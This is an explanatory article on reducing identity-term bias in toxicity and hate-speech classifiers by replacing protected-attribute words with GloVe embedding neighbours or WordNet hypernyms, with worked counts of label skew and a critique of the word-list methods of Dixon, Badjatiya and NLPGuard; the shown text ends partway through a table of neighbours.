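# Debiasing training text by replacing identity words with embedding neighbours or WordNet hypernyms: how the methods work and where they break

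## Why identity words mislead classifiers, and the two word resources used to replace them

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as abusive and harmless comments. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, and it often learns, without anyone intending it, to treat a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" as itself a sign of abuse. One family of remedies replaces these words in the training examples and then trains the classifier again. The replacements come either from a word embedding (a table of numbers learned from how people use words) or from WordNet (a database that links words to broader and narrower ones).

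*NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of harmless sentences that were labelled toxic by a toxicity classifier, which estimates the probability that a comment is abusive. The classifier gave 0.88 to "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged.", 0.62 to "The homosexual marriage bill will be debated soon! I am in favor!" and 0.53 to "I like this city! There are many black people!" Greco and colleagues found that "gay", "homosexual" and "black" were among the words that raised the scores most. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) isolates the effect better with a pair of sentences that differ by only one word. Toxicity classifiers predict that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not.

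Identity words, or protected-attribute words, name or mark a characteristic protected by law, such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Other words can also mislead a classifier. In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) report a hate speech classifier that scored "kat is a woman" at 0.63, "alice is a woman" at 0.23 and "My house is dirty" at 0.86. They call any word, protected or not, a bias-sensitive word if its presence alone pushes a classifier towards a label.

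How much harm this bias does depends on how a website uses the scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes three cases. If the site deletes every comment that scores above some threshold, its users will find it hard to discuss any subject where the word "gay" comes up naturally. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and other comments later. If the moderators publish in batches, the same bias may hurt nobody. The paper therefore uses "unintended bias" to describe the model and "unfairness" to describe the effect on people when the model is used.

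### Label skew

Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The 3% is the chance of the word given the label, whereas a classifier has to predict the label from the word. Calculating the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic also requires the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in the test set that Dixon and colleagues drew from the same source. If the training set has the same share, about 12,270 of its comments are toxic, and the counts are roughly as follows.

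| Word | Comments containing it | Of these, toxic | Share toxic | Label skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 639 | 368 | 58% | +48 points |
| queer | 77 | 37 | 48% | +38 points |
| homosexual | 256 | 98 | 38% | +29 points |
| muslim | 128 | 25 | 19% | +10 points |
| black | 767 | 86 | 11% | +2 points |
| atheist | 128 | 11 | 9% | −1 point |
| (all comments) | 127,820 | 12,271 | 9.6% | 0 |

Label skew is the difference between the share of toxic (or hateful) examples among sentences containing a word and the share in the whole dataset. The counts are estimates because the published percentages are rounded. A published "3%" could mean anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the true toxic share for "gay" could be between about 48% and 67%.

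A simple classifier illustrates the effect of a 48-point skew. It starts with the overall odds of toxicity and multiplies them by a factor for each word in a comment. The overall odds are 12,271 to 115,549, or about 0.11. Among comments containing "gay", they are 368 to 271, or about 1.36, so the word multiplies the odds by nearly 13. The classifier would give a short comment containing "gay" a 58% probability of being toxic if its other words don't change the odds.

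Neural networks can take context into account, so in principle they could separate the insult from the plain description. Dixon and colleagues argue that theirs did not because training rarely penalized it for relying on the word alone. When a word has only a few hundred examples, most of them toxic, this shortcut produces few errors, and the weights change only in response to errors.

Skew probably isn't the whole explanation. "Black" has a skew of about two points in the table, far too little to make a word-counting classifier flag a friendly sentence, but the classifier in Greco and colleagues' example (a different model) scored the sentence about black people at 0.53. Length may contribute, because Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be shorter, so a classifier may score any short sentence as more toxic. The count may also be misleading, because "black" describes cars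 and cats too, and those harmless uses could hide a stronger skew in the sentences where the word refers to people.

### Word embeddings and GloVe

A program that replaces words automatically needs some measure of which words are alike. Embeddings provide one, based on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook chapter *Embeddings* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach, because spinach appears in similar contexts.

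The simplest embedding just counts that company. Jurafsky and Martin take three words and count how often each of three other words occurs within a few words of them in Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in space. The usual measure of likeness between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

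cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N·w_N) / (|v| × |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

The top of the fraction is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps common words, which have bigger counts everywhere, from looking similar to everything. The result, the cosine, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For "cherry" and "information", the top is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716, the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is 0.996.

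Real embeddings compress the counts. The substitution methods use *GloVe* (Global Vectors), first released by the Stanford NLP Group in 2014, which typically gives each word between 50 and 300 numbers. GloVe's training starts from a table of how often every pair of words occurs together in a large body of text. It then adjusts the vectors until, for any two words, the top of the fraction above is close to the logarithm of their probability of occurring together. The individual numbers are no longer as easy to interpret as "times seen near pie", but the cosine works as before. A word's neighbour set is the K words in the vocabulary with the highest cosine to it.

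A neighbour is often not a synonym. In GloVe, the closest words to "frog" include "frogs" and "toad", but also "lizard" and several Latin names of frog groups. The Stanford NLP Group points out that "man" and "woman" count as similar because both describe human beings, although in another sense they are opposites. Neighbours also depend on how much surrounding text is counted. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with another kind of embedding in which the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side. With a window of five, they included Dumbledore and Malfoy, characters from the same story. For an identity word, a wide window could similarly bring up words people use when discussing a group, but a replacement should be a word that names a group.

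GloVe also has one vector per spelling, so "straight" the sexual orientation and "straight" the shape of a road share a vector. A word that was rare or absent in the source text has no vector. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained the embeddings on newer text. Their Wikipedia and newswire version includes "nonbinary", "latinx" and "lgbtqia", which its 2014 predecessor lacks. The first two are among the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues tested, so anyone using the older vectors has no neighbours to replace them with. Static embeddings are old technology, but Carlson and colleagues argue that they remain useful where data or computing power is short, or where people want to inspect what a system is doing.

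### WordNet

Lexicographers compiled WordNet, whereas embeddings are computed from counts. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a database of English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs whose basic entry is a synset, a group of words that share one meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. The noun "leaf" belongs to three, for the part of a plant, the sheet of paper and the hinged section of a table. In 1995 the database held more than 90,000 word senses. Open English Wordnet, a free database of the same design, now has 120,564 synsets.

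The hypernym method uses the links that run from a synset to a broader one, called its hypernym. For example, "colour" is a hypernym of "red". Hypernyms form chains, so that a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant. Every noun's chain ends at "entity", the root of the noun hierarchy. Chains can also fork, as *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the documentation of the common Python toolkit NLTK, shows with "dog", which has two immediate hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal".

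The hypernym of the noun "Muslim" is "religious person", according to HyperDic's *Muslim* entry, which draws on WordNet. The entry gives no broader term for the adjective. WordNet adjectives generally lack hypernyms, since Miller lists the relation only for nouns, with a similar one for verbs. This is awkward for debiasing because many identity words are used as adjectives ("black people", "if you are gay"), and a program has to go through a related noun to find a broader term. The program also has to decide which sense of a word applies in a given sentence. Miller writes that WordNet lists the possible senses but has no way to choose among them.

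### From adding sentences to replacing words

Dixon and colleagues kept the skewed comments unchanged and added harmless text from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share for each of the worst-affected words matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths. On the estimates above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 extra sentences, because 368 toxic comments would be 9.6% of roughly 3,830. They actually added 4,620 for all the words together. The new text did not need labelling by hand because Wikipedia articles are very rarely abusive. The team checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were non-toxic.

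Badjatiya and colleagues saw two drawbacks to adding sentences. Suitable ones can be hard to find, particularly abusive ones, and the other words in them may acquire a skew of their own. They proposed changing the existing sentences instead, and their paper introduced both of the substitutions discussed here, along with several other kinds of replacement. Neighbour substitution replaces each occurrence of a bias-sensitive word with a word drawn at random from its neighbour set. The draw is random because, if "gay" always became the same word, the 368 toxic comments would give that word the skew. Hypernym replacement pools a word's examples with those of a more general word. Once "Muslim" has become "person", its toxic examples sit among all the other sentences about persons, most of them presumably harmless, and the classifier no longer has a separate word to associate with toxicity.

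Five years later Greco and colleagues tested both substitutions again and compared them with plain deletion. They did this in NLPGuard, a system that finds the protected-attribute words behind a classifier's decisions and produces an altered training set. They were more explicit than their predecessors about the goal, which they call fairness through unawareness: an algorithm is fair if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. With a spreadsheet of job applicants, that would mean dropping the column for sex or race. Text has no such column, so Greco and colleagues instead require that words associated with protected characteristics play no part in the decision "unless necessary".

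The exception could be large. Badjatiya and colleagues define hate speech as speech that attacks people based on attributes such as race, religion or sex, so a classifier that ignored every word for these attributes might have trouble telling hatred from ordinary rudeness. Dixon and colleagues define the goal differently again, as a model that performs equally well whichever identity term a comment contains. Still, all three groups want a classifier that does not rely on the identity word to classify a comment.

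To debias a classifier by substitution, a developer first finds the words that sway it and looks up replacements in GloVe or WordNet. A script then replaces those words throughout the training data. Someone should check that the altered sentences still make sense and that their original labels are still correct. The developer then trains a new classifier on the altered data and measures whether it relies less on identity words while still catching abuse. Even if it does, the developer should look for bias that survives through proxy words such as "headscarf", which can reveal a person's religion without naming it.

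## Finding the words to replace

A word belongs on the replacement list if it sways the classifier and names or marks a protected group. Counting words or probing the classifier can show which words sway it, but not what they mean. A person who knows the language can pick out the words that name or mark a group, but has to guess which of them the classifier relies on.

### Hand-made lists

Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of identity terms by hand. They say it has 51 terms, but Badjatiya and colleagues, who reused it, print 50. Of the printed terms, 17 refer to ethnicity or nationality, 14 to sex, gender or sexual orientation, eight to religion, eight to age and three to disability. Not every term is more common in toxic comments. "Heterosexual", for example, appeared in 0.02% of toxic comments and 0.03% of comments overall.

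A list this short is easy to check, and every term on it can name a group, but it has odd gaps. It lacks "Hindu" and "woman". It includes "Muslim" without the plural "muslims", even though Badjatiya and colleagues use "muslims" as their example of a bias-sensitive word. "Millennial" is misspelled as "millenial", so a script that looks for exact spellings will find it only where commenters made the same mistake. Some of these gaps make sense because Dixon and colleagues also put the terms into test sentences such as "I am a ___ person", which call for singular adjectives, but real comments contain plurals too.

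### Counting words in each class

Badjatiya and colleagues wanted to generate the list automatically. One of their methods, which they call skewed occurrence across classes, needs only the labelled training data:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the training set and drop any word that does not exceed a cutoff, φ.
2. For each remaining word w, count the hateful examples that contain it, df⁺(w), and the neutral ones, df⁻(w). Keep the word if df⁺(w) > df⁻(w).
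3. Sort the surviving words by the total number of examples that contain them, df(w). Break ties by the hateful share, df⁺(w)/df(w).

They add that a standard dictionary of abusive words can keep openly hateful words off the list, since a hate speech classifier should react to those.

The Wikipedia counts estimated earlier from Dixon and colleagues' percentages show how step 2 works out.

| Word | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Label skew | Kept? |
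|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 368 | 271 | +48 points | yes |
| queer | 37 | 40 | +38 points | no |
| homosexual | 98 | 158 | +29 points | no |
| muslim | 25 | 103 | +10 points | no |
| black | 86 | 681 | +2 points | no |

"Queer" is so close to the threshold that rounding in the published percentages could decide whether it passes. But a word with a skew of 29 points shouldn't fail a test for skew. It can fail because step 2 compares the two counts with each other and ignores how common each class is. When only 9.6% of comments are toxic, a word has to be more than nine times as frequent in toxic comments as in the others to pass.

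On Twitter data the same test has the opposite fault. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon and had at least three crowdworkers label each tweet in a sample. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 5% were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% were neither. Badjatiya and colleagues merged the hateful and offensive tweets into one "hateful" class, which makes up a little over 80% of the data. A word used at the same rate in both classes will therefore appear in nearly five "hateful" tweets for every neutral one. A word fails the test only if it is about five times as frequent in neutral tweets as in "hateful" ones.

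Step 2 was supposed to filter out ordinary function words, but on Twitter it excludes almost nothing. Step 3 then moves the most common words to the top. The published list begins with "lol", "yo", "my", "ya", "girl", "wanna", "gotta", "dont", "yall" and "yeah", and of these only "girl" names a kind of person.

The merged classes also undermine one of the paper's examples. Badjatiya and colleagues attribute a harmless tweet's high score to the account name in it, because 13 of the 17 training tweets that mention the account (76%) are hateful. But 76% is slightly below the overall share of hateful tweets in this dataset.

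Their list for Wikipedia is "get", "youre", "nerd", "mom", "yourself", "kiss", "basement", "cant", "donkey", "urself" and "boi". It is hard to see how "get" qualified, since more than half of the comments containing it would have to be hateful. The data are apparently the same comments that Dixon and colleagues used (the training and development sets add up to exactly 127,820), and only about a tenth of those are hateful. "Gay" should have qualified on the estimates above but isn't on the list, perhaps because it was removed using the dictionary of abusive words. The published list may come from a slightly different procedure than the published algorithm.

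Ranking words by label skew would fix the problem with class sizes. "Homosexual" would get onto the Wikipedia list, and "my" would probably drop off the Twitter one. "Donkey" would stay, because people do use it as an insult.

### Scoring one word at a time

The other automatic method skips the training data and tests the classifier directly. Badjatiya and colleagues give it a text that consists of a single word w and record the highest probability it assigns to any class other than the neutral one:

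SPCPD(w) = max p(c | w), over all classes c except the neutral class

SPCPD stands for "skewed predicted class probability distribution". A word counts as bias-sensitive if its SPCPD score reaches a threshold τ, usually close to 0.5 when there are two classes. If a classifier gives the one-word text "muslims" a 0.81 probability of being hateful, the word's score is 0.81 and it goes on the list.

Anyone who can send text to a classifier can use this method. Badjatiya and colleagues tried it on Perspective API, Google's public toxicity scorer, with all 400,000 words in the GloVe vocabulary, then wrote harmless sentences containing high-scoring words. In August 2018, Perspective scored "that arab killed the plants" at 0.87, "those guys are nerds" at 0.83 and "can you throw that garbage please" at 0.74.

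With their own classifiers, the top words for Wikipedia were "pissed", "gotta", "sexist", "righteous", "kitten", "kidding", "snake", "wash", "jew" and "dude". Of these ten, only "jew" refers to a protected group. None of the top words for Twitter do: "feelin", "clap", "lovin", "gimme", "goodnight", "callin", "tryin", "screamin", "cryin" and "doin".

Class sizes may also partly explain this. A single word gives a classifier very little information, so its score may depend mostly on the class shares in the training data. On the Twitter data, a word would then score about 0.8, well over the threshold, even if the word itself had no effect on the score.

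The scores also seem unstable. Badjatiya and colleagues report how far from 0.5 the Twitter classifier scores the words on each list when given one word at a time. Their figures imply an average score of 0.94 for the words found by counting and 0.76 for the words found by scoring, even though a list of the highest scorers should have the higher average. The most likely explanation is that a word's score changes a good deal with each retraining. The team averaged its results over ten training runs because of high variance, and developers using this method should probably average the word scores in the same way before ranking them.

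Whether "gotta" is a mistake depends on the goal. Badjatiya and colleagues were looking for any word that misleads the classifier, and their classifier scored "i gotta go" at 0.71, so "gotta" is a correct find for their purpose. The output is nearly useless as a list of protected-attribute words. Replacing "nerd" or "donkey" would also remove some real evidence of abuse. Spellings such as "yall" and "tryin" are harder to judge because they name no group but, like proxy words, can hint at where a writer comes from.

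### Explaining the classifier, then labelling the words

NLPGuard, built by Greco and colleagues, finds the words to replace in two steps. Its Explainer component ranks the words that most influence the classifier, and its Identifier component then picks out those that refer to a protected characteristic.

The Explainer uses existing methods for tracing a classifier's decision back to single words. Greco and colleagues compared two. SHAP hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. Integrated Gradients works from inside the network, adding up how strongly the score responds to each word as the input moves from a blank text to the real one. Either way, a word gets one number for each time it occurs, and the Explainer averages them:

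importance(w) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Here aᵢ is the word's contribution at its i-th occurrence and n is the number of occurrences. Averaging lets rare, influential words rank high, but the rank of a word that occurs once depends on a single sentence.

The team ran a popular open-source toxicity classifier on 153,164 Wikipedia comments. It flagged 36,148 as toxic, and the Explainer analysed those. To check the rankings, the team deleted the top-ranked words from the comments, 50 at a time, and measured the drop in the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster at first with the words ranked by Integrated Gradients, which suggests that this method had identified the influential words more precisely. After 400 words had been deleted, the results of the two methods had roughly converged, so the team stopped there.

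The two lists of 400 words shared 307, or 77%, so nearly a quarter of the list depends on which explanation method the developer picks. Speed mattered as much as precision in the choice of method. Each explanation took about 0.2 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 30 seconds with SHAP. For 36,148 comments, that is about two hours with Integrated Gradients and twelve and a half days with SHAP.

For the Identifier, Greco and colleagues used the nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act 2010: race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, disability, age, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, the definitions and asked it to assign each of the 400 words to one category or none, with a reliability score from 0 to 100 and a reason. It assigned "homosexual" to sexual orientation with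 a score of 100 and "headscarf" to religion and belief with a score of 90.

About five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the same question for each word. A word counted as protected if the votes for the nine categories together outnumbered the votes for "none of the above". Two experts from the research team also labelled all 400 words independently, and the team checked which words were in a fixed dictionary of 51 terms from the earlier papers.

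Agreement between labellers is easy to overstate here, because most of the words are plainly not protected and even careless labellers will agree on those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people had marked the same number of words at random. The two experts would have agreed on about 71% of the words by chance. Their kappa of 0.81 means they actually agreed on about 95%, or 378 of the 400. The same arithmetic gives a rough count of the words each labeller shared with the first expert.

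| Labeller | Words marked, of 400 | κ with expert 1 | κ with expert 2 | Shared with expert 1 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 72 | – | 0.81 | – |
| Expert 2 | 66 | 0.81 | – | 58 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 61 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 53 |
| Fixed dictionary | 9 | low | low | at most 9 |

On these estimates, the language model caught about 61 of the first expert's 72 words and added 32 that the expert had left out. The crowdworkers caught about 53 and added about 55. A newer model may well do better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old. The crowdworkers' result may reflect weak quality control. To weed out random answers, the team checked whether people could tell that "friendly" is not toxic and that an obvious insult is, but someone can pass that check without understanding what a protected characteristic is.

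The dictionary yields only 9 words in the table, so a developer who relied on this hand-made list would probably have missed most of the protected words driving this classifier. It probably missed some because it lacks plurals and some others because it lacks slurs.

Slurs are a problem for the Identifier too. A racial slur refers to race, and neither the model's instructions nor the crowdworkers' question excludes slurs. If the Identifier marks a slur, the developer will replace or delete one of the clearest signs of hate speech in the training data. The dictionary of abusive words that Badjatiya and colleagues suggest would guard against this, as long as it doesn't also contain words like "gay".

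A list made this way also fits only one classifier and one kind of text. When Greco and colleagues ran the same toxicity classifier on 439,163 company reviews, 76 of the top 400 words were protected, down from 93. For classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, the count ranged from 18 for attorneys to 43 for nurses, and the words for nurses included "she" and "her". The Identifier takes about 1.3 seconds per word, so making a new list for each use is quick.

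### Words with several meanings

All of these methods produce a list of spellings, and a script that uses such a list will change every occurrence, whatever the word means in context. Greco and colleagues give the example of "black", which describes a person's race in a complaint that black men and lesbians are hired quickly, but only a colour in "I bought a new black desk". Dixon and colleagues had already named "white" and "black" as words that their method handled poorly for this reason. Their list also includes "straight", "old" and "blind", and on Wikipedia's discussion pages "old" probably describes versions of an article more often than people.

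Checking the part of speech won't help with the desk example, because "black" is an adjective in both sentences. In a preliminary experiment, Greco and colleagues showed the language model up to ten sentences containing the word before asking for a label. The labels with and without context overlapped by 75%, and some contradicted each other, especially when the sentences were long. The overlap doesn't show which set of labels was right. Context might have corrected mistakes, or long passages might have confused the model.

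Some occurrences of the word "black" need replacing and others don't, so the word has to be judged in each sentence rather than labelled once. Greco and colleagues plan to do this in a later version, but they warn that having people label thousands of words in context would be expensive and might add noise.

A richer lexicon could supply part of what is missing. *TIDE* (2023) describes one called TIDAL, with 1,419 main English entries, more than 13,709 related forms and 15,270 entries for context or sense. It records each word's part of speech, identity group and connotation, among other things. This lexicon would cover "muslims" and list a race-related sense of "black", but a program would still have to work out which sense a given sentence uses.

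### What makes a good list

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, set out six criteria for the words on such a list. They wrote the criteria for a related task, counting how often a body of text mentions each group and then evening out the numbers, but most also apply to replacement. The failing words below are their examples, except "Millenial", which comes from the hand-made list above.

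| A word should be | Meaning | A word that fails |
|---|---|---|
| a category label | it refers to a group of people or a member of one | "cow" as a female word |
| linguistically correct | the spelling is right, for instance | "millenial" |
| unambiguous | it belongs to one group only | "parent" for middle age |
| free of association | it doesn't rest on a stereotype or typical job | "nurse" as a female word |
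| simple | it doesn't combine a label with a neutral word | "male developer" |
| not a proper name | names are poor evidence of group membership | "Markus" for Christianity |

They also recommend including plurals and counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride".

"Donkey" and "gotta" fail the first criterion. "Headscarf" fails the fourth, but NLPGuard's Identifier accepted it, so the two approaches disagree. The word is a bad choice for counting mentions of Muslims because many people who wear a headscarf aren't Muslim, though it may be worth catching to stop a classifier from using religion. The third criterion doesn't address "black" in "black desk", since it concerns words that could fit two groups, not words with an unrelated second meaning.

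Görge and colleagues also tested how well a language model can write a word list from scratch. They asked for 300 words in each of 15 runs, then removed duplicates and words that never occurred in a reference body of text. A member of the team checked the top candidates against the six criteria. GPT-4.1's raw lists for gender contained about 80% of the words on a respected published list, compared with about 53% for Llama 3.3-70B. But the human check cut 324 pairs of gender words to 142. For religion, the checker looked at the first 100 candidates for each group and kept 75 for Islam, 53 for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism. The rejected words included "monk" for Buddhism, "European" for Christianity and "conservative" for Judaism. If such words had stayed on the lists, a replacement script would have changed sentences about European trade or conservative politicians.

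Published lists need the same check. When Görge and colleagues applied their criteria to the published gender list, 51 of its 222 pairs failed. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. Some lists had stereotypes built in. One for "domestic work" contained "mom" and "mum", so the list itself would link housework to women in any measurement that used it. In one pair of lists, the "Black names" and the "white names" both included Harris and Robinson.

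The choice of word list can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno took several published lists of female words and measured how close each came to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. The two genres looked alike with some lists but clearly different with others. Antoniak and Mimno were measuring bias, not replacing words, but researchers who debias by substitution also reuse earlier lists. Badjatiya and colleagues took up the 50 or so terms that Dixon and colleagues chose for Wikipedia comments, and those terms later went into the dictionary that matched only nine of NLPGuard's 400 words. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for each choice, and repeating the analysis with a different list to see whether the result holds.

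## Replacing a word with its nearest neighbours in an embedding

After listing the words to replace, the developer needs a replacement for each one. Badjatiya et al. and Greco et al. both took replacements from GloVe embeddings, and between them they describe four methods.

### The four procedures

Badjatiya and colleagues' basic method is a random draw:

1. For each listed word w, look up its K nearest neighbours in GloVe.
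2. Add w itself, which makes a set of K + 1 words.
3. At every occurrence of w in the training data, pick one word from the set at random and write it in w's place.

Because w belongs to its own set, about one in every K + 1 occurrences stays unchanged. The paper gives no value for K. It argues that a mixture of replacements adds variety to the sentences, which should have the same effect as adding examples to balance the classes.

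NLPGuard leaves w out of the set of neighbours. Greco and colleagues set K to 5 and use 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, so every occurrence of "gay" in the training data becomes one of the five words nearest to it.

For each sentence that contains w, another NLPGuard method adds five new sentences to the training set, each with w replaced by a different neighbour. Greco and colleagues don't specify whether the original sentence stays. About 6,000 of the 159,571 Wikipedia comments in their training set contained a listed word, and the method added about 108,000 comments. That is about 18 for each affected comment rather than five, presumably because many of them contain several listed words.

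Badjatiya and colleagues also tried replacing w with a placeholder that has a vector of its own. The program works out which part of speech w is in the sentence, finds the nearest words that people use as the same part of speech, and averages their vectors. The average is the centroid, the middle of the group:

c = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

The m vectors include w's own. The paper sets the number of neighbours to five, so m is five or six, depending on whether w counts as one of the five. The classifier then receives c wherever it would have received the vector for w.

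The centroid is closer to w than the neighbours are. If w and five neighbours all have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one another, the centroid of the six has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with w. A classifier that reads the placeholder therefore gets an input quite similar to the original.

### What happens to the label skew

An invented example shows how each procedure changes the counts. Suppose that w occurs in 100 hateful and 20 neutral sentences, so 83% of its sentences are hateful. One of its neighbours occurs in 100 other sentences, 10 of them hateful. Another is in GloVe's vocabulary but never occurs in the training data. If w has five neighbours in all, the average results are as follows.

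| Procedure | The word w | Neighbour with 10 hateful sentences in 100 | Neighbour absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 120 sentences, 83% hateful | 100 sentences, 10% hateful | none |
| Draw from w and five neighbours | 20 sentences, 83% | 120 sentences, 22% | 20 sentences, 83% |
| Draw from five neighbours only | none | 124 sentences, 24% | 24 sentences, 83% |
| One copy per neighbour | 120 sentences, 83% (none if the originals go) | 220 sentences, 50% | 120 sentences, 83% |
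| Centroid placeholder | none, but the placeholder has 120 sentences, 83% | 100 sentences, 10% | none |

When the draw includes w, each of the six words gets a sixth of w's sentences. That leaves w in about 17 hateful and 3 neutral sentences. Its hateful share is still 83%, because the draw ignores the labels and so removes hateful and neutral sentences in proportion. The neighbour gains about 17 hateful and 3 neutral sentences, which raises its hateful share from 10% to 22%.

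To reduce the proportion of sentences containing w that are hateful to 10% using Dixon and colleagues' method of adding examples, the developer would have to add 880 neutral sentences containing w. The random draw adds no sentences, so it spreads the skew over more words without cancelling it.

A better way of choosing replacements wouldn't solve this. If each of the five neighbours starts with 10 hateful sentences in 100, the six words together occur in 620 sentences, of which 150 (24%) are hateful. Moving sentences among the six words can't bring all of them below 24%. A program that used the labels could keep w in its 20 neutral sentences and only two hateful ones, lowering its hateful share to 9%, but spreading the other 98 hateful sentences evenly among the neighbours would raise each neighbour's share to about 25%. NLPGuard replaces w everywhere and distributes its sentences evenly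 among the neighbours, so each ends up at 24%.

The outcome is worse if the neighbours are rare. Most words in GloVe's vocabulary will never occur in a given training set. A neighbour that is new to the data appears only in sentences where it replaced a listed word, and 83% of those are hateful. Badjatiya and colleagues guard against this with WordNet by accepting only replacements that already occur in the training data, but they state no such condition for embedding neighbours. A test that covers only the listed words would also miss these newly skewed ones.

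The random draw could still help by making w rare. A classifier is less likely to learn a shortcut from 20 sentences than from 120, and many classifiers ignore rare words. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier that keeps only words with at least five occurrences. Under such a rule, a listed word that occurs 24 times would fall to about four occurrences and drop out of the vocabulary. This would amount to deleting the word, and it would do little for common words like "black".

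Making copies does the most damage to the neighbours. In the example, it creates 500 new hateful sentences and 100 new neutral ones. It also repeats every other word in those sentences, so if w often occurs near "marriage", then "marriage" appears in many more hateful examples too. Of the NLPGuard methods, only this one clearly made the classifier less accurate.

With the centroid, the placeholder appears in all of w's sentences, with the same labels. This renames the word but leaves the skew at 83%, so judging by the counts alone, the method does nothing. Yet it had the best bias scores in most of Badjatiya and colleagues' comparisons. Either averaging the vectors has a benefit that the counts don't measure, or the scores are misleading.

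### Why the original words come back

The example has only one listed word, but real lists contain many words that are likely to be neighbours of each other. If "gay" and "lesbian" are both on the list and each is among the other's five neighbours, NLPGuard's draw will replace a fifth of the occurrences of "lesbian" with "gay", reintroducing a word it removed elsewhere. If "lesbian" also appears in 100 hateful and 20 neutral sentences, "gay" ends up in 24 sentences, 83% of them hateful.

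Greco and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Of the original 93 protected words, 36 remained influential after NLPGuard's draw and 21 after deletion. Greco and colleagues suggest that replacement did less well because it can introduce new protected words, but the retrained classifiers relied on about as many new ones after deletion (19) as after the draw (20).

Even deletion left 21, so the counts can't fully explain the result. Neural networks don't treat each word separately. *Power of Explanations* (2022) trained a hate speech classifier to give less weight to certain words. The classifier was built from BERT, a language model that represents similar words with similar vectors. The weights of other words shifted too, and these shifts were more closely linked to those of the targeted words when the vectors were more similar. Increases in weight could spread in the same way, so a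 network trained on hateful sentences containing "lesbian" may also become more likely to classify sentences containing "gay" as hateful, even if "gay" no longer occurs in the data.

This is a particular problem for Badjatiya and colleagues because their classifier takes GloVe vectors as input, and they choose replacements whose GloVe vectors are close to the original word's. These replacements therefore change the classifier's input less than any other words would.

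Much of a text's information can survive neighbour substitution. In *Rethinking Clinical De-identification*, Abdalla (2022) replaced every word in a large collection of medical notes with a random neighbour, to protect patients' privacy rather than to remove bias. The result is barely readable, but a simple classifier could still sort the notes into ten diagnostic categories. With five neighbours per word, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) fell only from 78 to 77. When classifiers had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, none lost as much as 8 points.

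The simple classifier used counts of words and short phrases, so it had no word vectors showing which words were alike. The neighbours themselves carried the information about the diagnosis. This was good for Abdalla, because researchers could still use the protected notes, but it is discouraging for debiasing. A method that preserves the link between "cirrhosis" and a diagnosis will probably preserve much of the link between "gay" and toxicity. The comparison isn't exact, because Abdalla ran the whole task on altered text, whereas a debiased toxicity classifier has to classify unaltered comments.

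### What the neighbours are

The neighbours' meanings also matter, and the arithmetic doesn't account for them. Two studies that tried to remove gender information from GloVe published lists of neighbours to show that they had left ordinary words mostly unchanged. In the table below, the lists for "vital", "photoshop" and "period" come from *Shielded Representations* (2023), and the others come from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022). All the lists show neighbours in the original vectors.

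| Word | Three nearest neighbours in GloVe | Relation to the word |
|---|---|---|
| vital | crucial, important, essential | near-synonyms |
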